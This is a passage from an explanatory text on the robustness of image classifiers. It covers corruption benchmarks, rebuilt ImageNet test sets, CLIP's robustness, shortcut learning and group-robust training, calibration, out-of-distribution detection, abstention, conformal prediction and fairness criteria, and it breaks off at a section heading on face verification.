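Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. For each corruption, they add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

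On corrupted images, ResNet-50's error rate averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, ranging from 57% for changes in brightness to 89% for blur resembling frosted glass. On clean images, its error rate was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 had therefore removed a smaller share of the errors on corrupted images than on clean ones.

A second measure subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, so it counts only the errors that the corruption adds. If fog raised AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to 80% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 60.4%, both rates would rise by 36.5 points and ResNet-50 would score 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between the two networks by this measure, which suggests that newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

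The benchmark's rules discourage training on its own corruptions, since a network trained to handle one kind of blur may still fail on another. This makes the test fair but somewhat artificial. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes an objection that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats every corrupted image as unexpected. For example, a camera on a foggy road records thousands of foggy frames in a row, and software could adjust to them.

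### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

Software can add fog to a photograph, but it cannot easily imitate all the ways one collection of photographs differs from another. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied such differences by building new test sets as similar as possible to the old ones. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which had supplied many of the originals, and kept to a similar upload period. They gave paid workers the same labelling task and chose ten images for each of the 1,000 classes.

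Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. In an initial test on CIFAR-10, people did not seem to do worse on the new images.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had overfitted to the old test set. They had reused the same images for almost ten years and kept whichever designs scored best on them. If that were the cause, recent models would have gained on the old images without gaining much on the new ones. Instead, Recht and colleagues found that the two accuracies followed a straight line:

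new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This rules out the worst kind of overfitting, but not a kind that lowers every model's accuracy on the new set by the same amount.

The other possibility was that the new images were harder. To test this, Recht and colleagues used each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that it shows the named class. They built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of candidates, each with a different average selection frequency.

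| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest-scoring images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images scored 0.71 with the same workers. The main version of the new test set (first row) therefore looked slightly easier than the original, which left the 11.8-point drop unexplained.

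Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was biased. Only about ten workers saw each image, so the measured share who accepted it depended partly on chance. Suppose each worker accepts a clear image with probability 0.9 and an unclear one with probability 0.5, and that 90% of the original images are clear but only 30% of the raw Flickr pool. Among images that exactly seven of ten workers accept, about 82% of the originals are clear, compared with 17% of those from the pool. Matching the two sets by score therefore fills the new one with images that are harder, on average, than originals with the same score.

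When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained. As they predicted, matching the images with five workers instead of ten, which makes the scores noisier, increased the drop from 12 to 14 points.

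Most of the original drop was therefore an unintended result of how the new set was built. But after the correction, the models still seem fragile in another way, because a gap of 4.5 points in how readily people recognised the objects lowered the models' accuracy by about eight points.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the straight-line relationship was common. They compared more than 3,000 trained models on pairs of test sets, one from the training source and one from elsewhere. They stretched both accuracy scales with Φ⁻¹, the function used in the certificates from randomised smoothing, and plotted each model as a point.

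A straight line relating models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on new data accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet set and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. For animal photographs from cameras in new places, the figure was 88.1% for models first trained on ImageNet and 53.6% for those that were not. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more images from the same source only moved it along the line.

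Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

On the stretched scale, accuracy on any test set rises linearly with a model's skill, so models' accuracies on two test sets are also linearly related. If both sets have σ = 1 and the second has a mean difficulty 0.5 higher, a model that scores 64% on the first scores 50% on the second, and one that scores 86% on the first scores 76% on the second. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that the same images are hard for all models, which may not be true.

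The line makes it possible to separate robustness from general ability. A better model usually scores higher on shifted data simply because it scores higher on everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the accuracy the line predicts. The formula for the rebuilt ImageNet set predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the old images will get 68.6% on the new ones. If it gets 74% instead, its effective robustness is 5.4 points.

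A method with a high ρ may still not be worthwhile, because it can lower both accuracies and leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues also calculate relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted data with the method minus its accuracy on the same data without it.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods for improving robustness helped little or not at all on unmodified photographs from new sources. Training on far more data sometimes helped, at best reducing the accuracy drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test set from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. However, one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than its accuracy on the original test set predicted.

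These measurements also confirm that robustness to attacks differs from robustness to new test data. Among models that were not ordinary ImageNet networks, effective robustness on the rebuilt set had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to attacks and 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Recht and colleagues tested fell almost exactly on the trend line.

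Adversarial training helped more when the shift was very small. On one set of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the line, but their accuracy on the shifted frames was still 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary networks.

### Why CLIP did better

CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, was the first model to be much more accurate on shifted data than its accuracy on the standard test set predicted. Ordinary ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt test set, while CLIP models lost about 6. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on standard and shifted data by up to 75%.

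CLIP's robustness gain almost disappeared when its developers adapted the model to ImageNet using all of the dataset's labelled training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models lost some robustness after such training but kept a significant part of it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, outside natural distribution shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

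CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. A CLIP model trained on these images and texts was about as robust as standard ImageNet models of similar accuracy. They also trained a network without a language model on 15 million varied web images, using the captions only to find class names, and it matched the robustness of CLIP-style training.

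Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the diversity of its training images. The size of the dataset did not explain it, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing how accuracy on the original test set relates to accuracy under new conditions. Captions helped indirectly by making it possible to use a varied collection of images that nobody had labelled by hand.

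"Diverse" could mean only that the training data already contained pictures like those in the tests. Outsiders cannot check this for the original CLIP because OpenAI has not released its training data, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out. Researchers instead study LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images that others have used to train their own CLIP models.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION contains near copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, while ImageNet's own training set contains near copies of 0.04%. They then took about 201 million training images and removed the 8.3 million that were more similar to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet's training set.

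A CLIP model trained without close matches to the test sketches scored 44.8% on them, compared with 50.2% when the matches were included. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%. The close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The earlier study's removal left many other drawings in the training data. If a test image showed a sketched dog, sketches of cats and horses could remain. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted the images by style instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Even after the earlier study's most thorough removal, at least 6.4% of the images, about 12 million, were renditions.

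They then trained CLIP only on 57 million images that their classifier had marked as natural, and it did significantly worse on renditions. This suggests that the model that had scored 44.8% on sketches learned to read them partly from the millions of drawings in its training data, though few of those closely resembled the test images.

Given these results, both explanations can be true for drawings and paintings. Diverse training data helps a great deal, and much of that help comes from including the style used in the test. The results explain less about the rebuilt ImageNet set, which consists of photographs. Removing close matches to that set from the training data hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on it, and a lack of drawings in training would not obviously matter for photographs.

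### Where the line fails

Models trained in the ordinary way can also depart from the line. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumour tissue on microscope slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a new hospital. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

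A buyer could not have told these models apart by testing them on slides from the familiar hospitals. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and varying the training images more strongly reduced it without eliminating it. (Whether such a model at least becomes less confident at the new hospital is a question for the next section.)

The way researchers choose test images can also make the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on a shifted test set nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, but above that level each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering images in this way does not necessarily produce a harder shift. It may mostly select images that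 were hard for one generation of models.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to recognise. Shortcuts help explain why a model can do well on familiar data and fail elsewhere. For example, a model that recognises boats by the water around them would fail to recognise a boat on land.

The best-known example is texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly labelled this a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet tended to label it an elephant. When the researchers trained a network on images whose textures they had replaced at random, it relied much more on shape, so the preference for texture came from the training data and not only from the network's design.

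Texture belongs to the object, and in ordinary photographs it is a good guide to the class. Relying on it becomes a problem when it is missing, as in a line drawing. An ordinary ImageNet model would be expected to score 14% on sketches, which is consistent with a heavy reliance on texture, although sketches also lack colour and background.

In medical images, a network may rely on cues unrelated to the disease. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospitals. They found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, and that pneumonia was far more common in one system than in another. The pneumonia networks often performed worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

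Suppose two hospitals each supply 10,000 X-rays, and 30% of the images from the first show pneumonia but only 1% of those from the second. A program that flags every X-ray from the first hospital catches 3,000 of the 3,100 cases, or 97%, without using any signs of disease. It also raises 7,000 false alarms, but a network that combines the hospital cue with some real signs of disease can score very well on the pooled data. The hospital cue is useless at a third hospital.

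DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in systems for detecting COVID-19. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients often came from different collections, and the networks used differences between the collections, such as technicians' markings on the film and the patient's position. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers found these cues with heat maps and other methods.

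Known shortcuts may not explain every failure. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that chest X-ray classifiers are unreliable even where nobody has identified a misleading cue. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on misleading cues as common across machine learning benchmarks and warns that average accuracy can be high while performance is unacceptably poor for some subgroups, which may be defined by race or gender.

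### What an average hides

Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, water or land.

Suppose there are 1,000 training images of two kinds of bird, 500 of each. One rule classifies the images using only the background, while another uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time on any background.

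| Group | Training images | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Land birds on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Water birds on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Land birds on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All training images | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

The background rule has the higher average accuracy, so training for average accuracy favours it. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the predefined group where the model is least accurate, is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the bird rule. If the four groups became equally common, the background rule's overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%.

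Real networks use a mixture of cues and do not fail as completely as this. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on Waterbirds after ordinary training.

### Training for the worst group

One remedy changes the goal of training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, looks for weights θ that keep the loss J low on the worst group instead of on average:

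min over θ of max over groups g of E[ J(θ, x, y) in group g ]

The inner maximum only compares a few groups, so it costs far less to compute than the one in adversarial training. In its usual form, the program repeats this cycle:

1. Compute the model's average loss on each group.
2. Increase the importance of the groups with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the total loss, with each group counted according to its importance.

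For example, suppose all four groups start with an importance of 0.25, and the loss is 0.1 on the two matching groups and 2.0 on the two mismatched ones. The program multiplies each group's importance by e raised to half its loss, then rescales the results to add up to one. The matching groups fall to about 0.14 each and the mismatched ones rise to about 0.36. After more cycles, a network that relies on the background can no longer keep its total loss low.

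Another remedy is to retrain only the last layer, a linear classifier applied to the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued that ordinary training often produces good features for the real object as well as for the shortcut, but that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting, fits a new last layer on a small dataset in which the groups are equally common.

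Suppose a network computes a background feature g, which is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a bird feature b, which is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird and is correct 90% of the time in every group. If the score for "water bird" is 3g + b, g always determines the prediction. In a balanced set, g is uncorrelated with the label, so retraining the last layer on that set pushes g's weight towards zero. The score then depends on b, and worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%. Retraining the last layer would not have helped if the earlier layers had never learned b.

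Both methods need someone to record the group of each image they use, which Kumar tries to avoid. A network that relies on the background has to fit the few mismatched training images one by one, and Kumar argues that this makes its predictions on them fragile. After training, the method applies a fixed change to every training image and treats those whose predictions flip as likely members of the rare groups. Retraining with more weight on these images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels raised it to 85.8%, so the method achieved about four fifths of that gain without them. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with one strong, known shortcut, and a collection of scans with several weak shortcuts could be much harder to sort this way.

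*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that very small groups also hampered two methods that use group labels, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting. Validation results consistently overestimated how well the corrected models performed. In one experiment with photographs of celebrities, the setting with the best validation result did worse on the test data than another available setting.

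A network can ignore a group with few images during training, and the same scarcity makes it hard to check whether a correction has worked. If a group has only two validation images, a model that guesses between two classes gets both right a quarter of the time, so a search over 20 settings would produce about five models that appear perfect on that group by luck.

### How much special methods add

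The case for special methods is weaker when the new conditions are unknown. In domain generalisation, a model is trained on several sources, such as photographs and paintings, and tested on a source that was not in its training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight methods designed for this task with carefully tuned ordinary training. Taori and colleagues report that ordinary training did as well or better.

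This is consistent with the gains on Waterbirds, where researchers know which correlation will break and test on the same four groups that appear in the training data. A hospital that installs a scan reader usually doesn't know which correlations will break, but it can test the system on its own labelled scans. On the tumour slides, such a test would have separated the models that scored 95% from those that did no better than chance.

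## Whether a model knows when it is wrong

An image classifier usually gives a probability, called its confidence, with each answer. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is different from recognising images unlike the training data and from declining to answer, and a calibrated model may still answer every question, even when its confidence is low. A program that flags unfamiliar images will not necessarily flag the ones a model gets wrong. It may miss a blurred photograph of a common cat, which is familiar but hard to classify, and flag a sharp photograph of a rare breed, which may be easy.

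### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. Few answers in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

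ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, which fall into two bins.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.8 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Confidence of 0.8 or less | 40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. The model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, and both gaps increase the ECE.

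A model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that always stating the overall frequency of each class gives perfect calibration. If 10% of scans show a tumour, a program that answers "healthy, 90% confident" every time is right 90% of the time but misses every tumour. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), can distinguish this program from a more useful one. This program scores 0.09. A program that gives a tumour probability of 0.73 to a tenth of the scans and 0.03 to the rest is just as well calibrated, if both figures are accurate, but gets a better (lower) score of 0.046.

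The ECE also depends on the number of bins. If each bin holds a single answer, its accuracy is either 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is always 0.8 would have an average ECE of 32%. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that among networks of one design, the more accurate ones looked better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse calibrated with others.

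### From overconfidence to underconfidence

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that deep networks of the time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s. They could not prove the cause, but suggested that once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident.

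Temperature scaling corrects a model's overconfidence by dividing all of its scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog give "car" a probability of 0.87. With T = 2, the scores become 1.6, 2.55 and −0.85, and the probability falls to 0.70. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held back from training. The highest score stays highest, so the model's answers do not change.

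This reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which multiplied the scores by a table of adjustable weights, overfitted the held-back images and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

Later networks did not continue the trend. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. More training data did not explain the difference, since one older design had an ECE of about 1.8% after temperature scaling whether its developers first trained it on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected the design itself mattered, because neither of the newer ones relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters of earlier networks.

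Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three more recent networks were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt uses convolutions and the other two underconfident networks are transformers, so convolutions alone cannot explain the change from overconfidence to underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects of design, training data and training method.

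### Confidence in new conditions

A value of T chosen on familiar images may be unsuitable for unfamiliar ones. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made the same way as ImageNet-C. The table gives the median ECE over these versions and the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of them exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
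|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. If the networks disagree about a strange image, the average is less confident than the individual networks. Ten networks need ten times the computation of one, but five gave most of the benefit.

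Hekler and colleagues found that their underconfident networks became better calibrated on ImageNet as the images became more corrupted. Corruption raises a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, which partly offset the underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence in advance, so it can worsen calibration on corrupted images. At the highest level of corruption, it raised the expected calibration error of a network called EVA by 3.4 points.

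The cancellation did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, and both calibration and accuracy worsened for every design. They tested artificial corruptions, not scans from another hospital, but the result gives little reason to expect that lower confidence would have revealed the tumour models' failure at a new hospital.

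### Recognising unfamiliar images

A detector of unfamiliar images usually gives each image a score and flags it if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the model's highest class probability. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector would flag an image whose most likely class has a probability of 0.5. Other detectors use the raw class scores or measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

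Whether an image should count as unfamiliar depends on the list of classes. Suppose a model has learned "dog" and "vehicle" from photographs that include no poodles. "Dog" is still the right answer for a poodle, and flagging the picture would block that answer. If the classes are individual breeds and poodle is not among them, every available answer is wrong and the model should flag the picture. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives a less clear case, in which the dog-or-vehicle model is shown a cat. The model may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case it is unclear whether the cat is a new class or an unusual example of an old one.

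One solution is for an unsure model to give a less specific answer. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) lets a model that is unsure of a Labrador's breed answer "dog" instead of rejecting the picture. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) applies the same idea with a confidence threshold of 0.6. At the second level of its hierarchy, 5.92% of the samples fell below the threshold and received a broader label instead of being left without a valid one.

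Many tests of detectors mix new classes with new image styles. *OpenOOD* (2022), a broad benchmark, has "near" test sets that differ from the training data only in their classes and "far" ones that also differ obviously in style. A detector can do well on a far set by responding to style alone. To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues collected 31,807 photographs of 637 new classes from the larger database that ImageNet's classes came from, and removed ambiguous classes by hand.

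One study tested nine detectors of unfamiliar images on 13 networks and measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | New classes from another source | New classes from ImageNet's source | Sketches of known classes against photographs of new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
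| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |

ASH-B beat the simplest detector by 5.5 points, but this lead disappeared when the new classes came from the same source as ImageNet. In the last column, sketches of known objects count as familiar. Every figure there is below 50%, which means the detectors more often rated a sketch of a known object, such as a dog, as stranger than a photograph of an object the model had never learned. In another test, zooming in on an ostrich hardly changed the classifier's confidence, but one newer detector went from ranking the picture as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images to ranking it as more familiar than only 61.4% of them.

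The highest class probability was better than the other eight detectors at catching the model's own mistakes, whatever their cause, in every test. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added tests that count known classes in new styles as familiar. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that the familiar and unfamiliar images in such tests can still differ in style, and proposes a benchmark that matches their styles.

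Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither low confidence nor distance from the training images in feature space is the same as unfamiliarity. A model may be unsure about a photograph because the animal falls between two breeds it has learned well, and sure about an unknown animal that resembles a known one. They also argue that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors.

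### Declining to answer

A model that is allowed to abstain answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Its coverage is the share of images it answers, and its selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model reads 100 scans. It is 98% confident on 50 of them and makes one error, 90% confident on 30 and makes three errors, and 70% confident on 20 and makes six errors. The last two columns of the table give the total penalty for errors and abstentions, counting each abstention as one unit.

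| Answers when confidence exceeds | Coverage | Selective error | Cost if an error costs 5 | Cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 50 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 5% | 40 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 2% | 55 | 70 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. If an error is c times as bad as an abstention, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above 1 − 1/c, which is 0.8 for c = 5 and 0.95 for c = 20. This rule needs calibrated confidence, because an overconfident model would give answers on scans it should leave to a doctor.

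To abstain usefully, a model must be not only calibrated but also less confident on the images it gets wrong than on those it gets right. The program that calls every scan healthy with 90% confidence is calibrated, but with the same confidence in every answer, it can only answer all the scans or none of them. Accuracy matters too. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate one had the lower total penalty at all abstention rates up to 70%.

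### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Minderer and colleagues list conformal prediction, the subject of a 2008 tutorial by Shafer and Vovk, among the alternatives to ECE. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. A common version with a 90% guarantee works like this:

1. Take 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gives to its correct class, so that a high score means a poor prediction.
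3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call the 900th q.
4. For a new image, return every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns an image probabilities of 0.55 for lion, 0.30 for tiger and 0.10 for leopard, the set contains lion and tiger.

The guarantee assumes that the 999 images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If no scores are tied, the new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, though a poor model produces large sets. Random draws from a single source are exchangeable. The guarantee can fail when conditions change, because scans from a new hospital,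 for example, are usually not exchangeable with the earlier images.

The 90% figure is an average, like overall accuracy, so a method can meet it while working badly for one group. (Researchers also call this figure coverage, but it differs from the coverage of a model that abstains.) Suppose 9,000 patients belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 93% of the majority and 63% of the minority, the average is 90%. Computing a separate q for each group gives each its own guarantee, but requires group labels and enough labelled images from each group. With fewer than nine labelled images from a group, the method can guarantee 90% only by returning every possible class.

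### Assistants and unanswerable questions

A multimodal assistant can state its confidence in words, but this may not match the probabilities its network computes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro that found such models severely overconfident when answering questions about pictures. The 2026 paper compared stated and internal confidence on the same answers from two small models, and concluded that only the internal confidence reflected the models' errors.

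A model can also answer confidently from general knowledge when it cannot tell what a picture shows. Asked the colour of a banana in a dark photograph, it may reply "yellow" without having made out the colour. *VL-Calibration* (2026) therefore trains models to state separate confidences for what they see and how they reason. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this method on two sizes of the model Qwen3-VL. The ECE fell, but the stated confidence did not follow the quality of the model's reasoning any more closely, and the link was weakest for the visual part. A model can therefore have a good ECE even when its confidence gives little information about the individual case, as with the program that always states the base rate.

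An assistant should decline to answer a question when the picture does not contain the answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading multimodal models on 2,079 samples and found that they rarely abstained under standard instructions. Even simple rules based on confidence did better. The models did abstain when the image or text was missing altogether, but when the evidence was degraded or contradictory, they tried to interpret it. Systems that combined several models abstained more successfully but lost some accuracy.

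A model that declines every question would get full marks on unanswerable ones. The MM-UPD benchmark, which *Dr. No* (2026) uses, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and reports dual accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers the first correctly and declines the second. A model that gets 80% of the answerable questions right and declines 60% of the unanswerable ones could have a dual accuracy from 40% to 60%.

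*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) finds further problems with such tests. Many offer "unanswerable" as an option, which prompts the model to consider it, a hint that ordinary users don't give. The tests can also contain shortcuts. For example, TUBench makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a simple classifier that saw only the image could pick out the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy. The paper's own benchmark uses unedited photographs that lack the information a question asks for.

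## What it means for a vision system to be fair

Researchers judge whether a vision system is fair by comparing its results for different groups, because an average can hide poor results for one group. A system can treat two groups equally by one measure but not by another, so researchers have to choose what to compare.

### Measures of equal treatment

Suppose a program flags scans that show signs of a disease, and researchers test it on 1,000 people from each of two groups. In group A, 100 people have the disease, and the program flags 80 of them and 20 healthy people. In group B, 200 people have the disease, and the program flags 160 of them and 40 healthy people.

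| Criterion | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Share of all scans the program reads correctly | 96% | 92% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of healthy people it flags | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of ill people it misses | 20% | 20% |
| Equal predictive value | Share of flagged people who are ill | 80% | 80% |
| Equal selection rates | Share of all people it flags | 10% | 20% |

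The program has equal false negative rates and equal predictive value, but it fails the other three criteria.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal selection rates "statistical parity" and considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require it. Statistical parity makes little sense for the scans, because a program that flagged 150 people in each group would flag at least 50 healthy people in group A and miss at least 50 ill people in group B.

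Another criterion is that a program should perform as well as possible for the group it serves worst, which is the goal of Group DRO training. This does not require equal performance. A program with 97% accuracy in group A and 93% in group B serves both groups better than one with 92% in both. An engineer can always achieve equality without helping anyone, by making a program worse for the group it serves best.

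### Harms that equal error rates leave in place

All of these criteria count errors but don't measure how much each error harms the person concerned. A photo-tagging program might mislabel one picture in 1,000 for every group, but label people from one group as the wrong profession and people from another as animals. The error rates would be equal, but the labels would demean the second group. Some labels are a problem even when a program applies them to everyone. *FACET* (2023), a fairness benchmark for vision models, warns that nobody can determine a person's gender from an image alone and that trying can harm people who are misgendered.

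Other objections concern how a system is used. If a government uses face recognition to identify everyone who attends a protest, making the system work equally well for all groups does not resolve the objection to mass surveillance, and higher accuracy would make the surveillance more effective.

### Verification, identification and the match threshold

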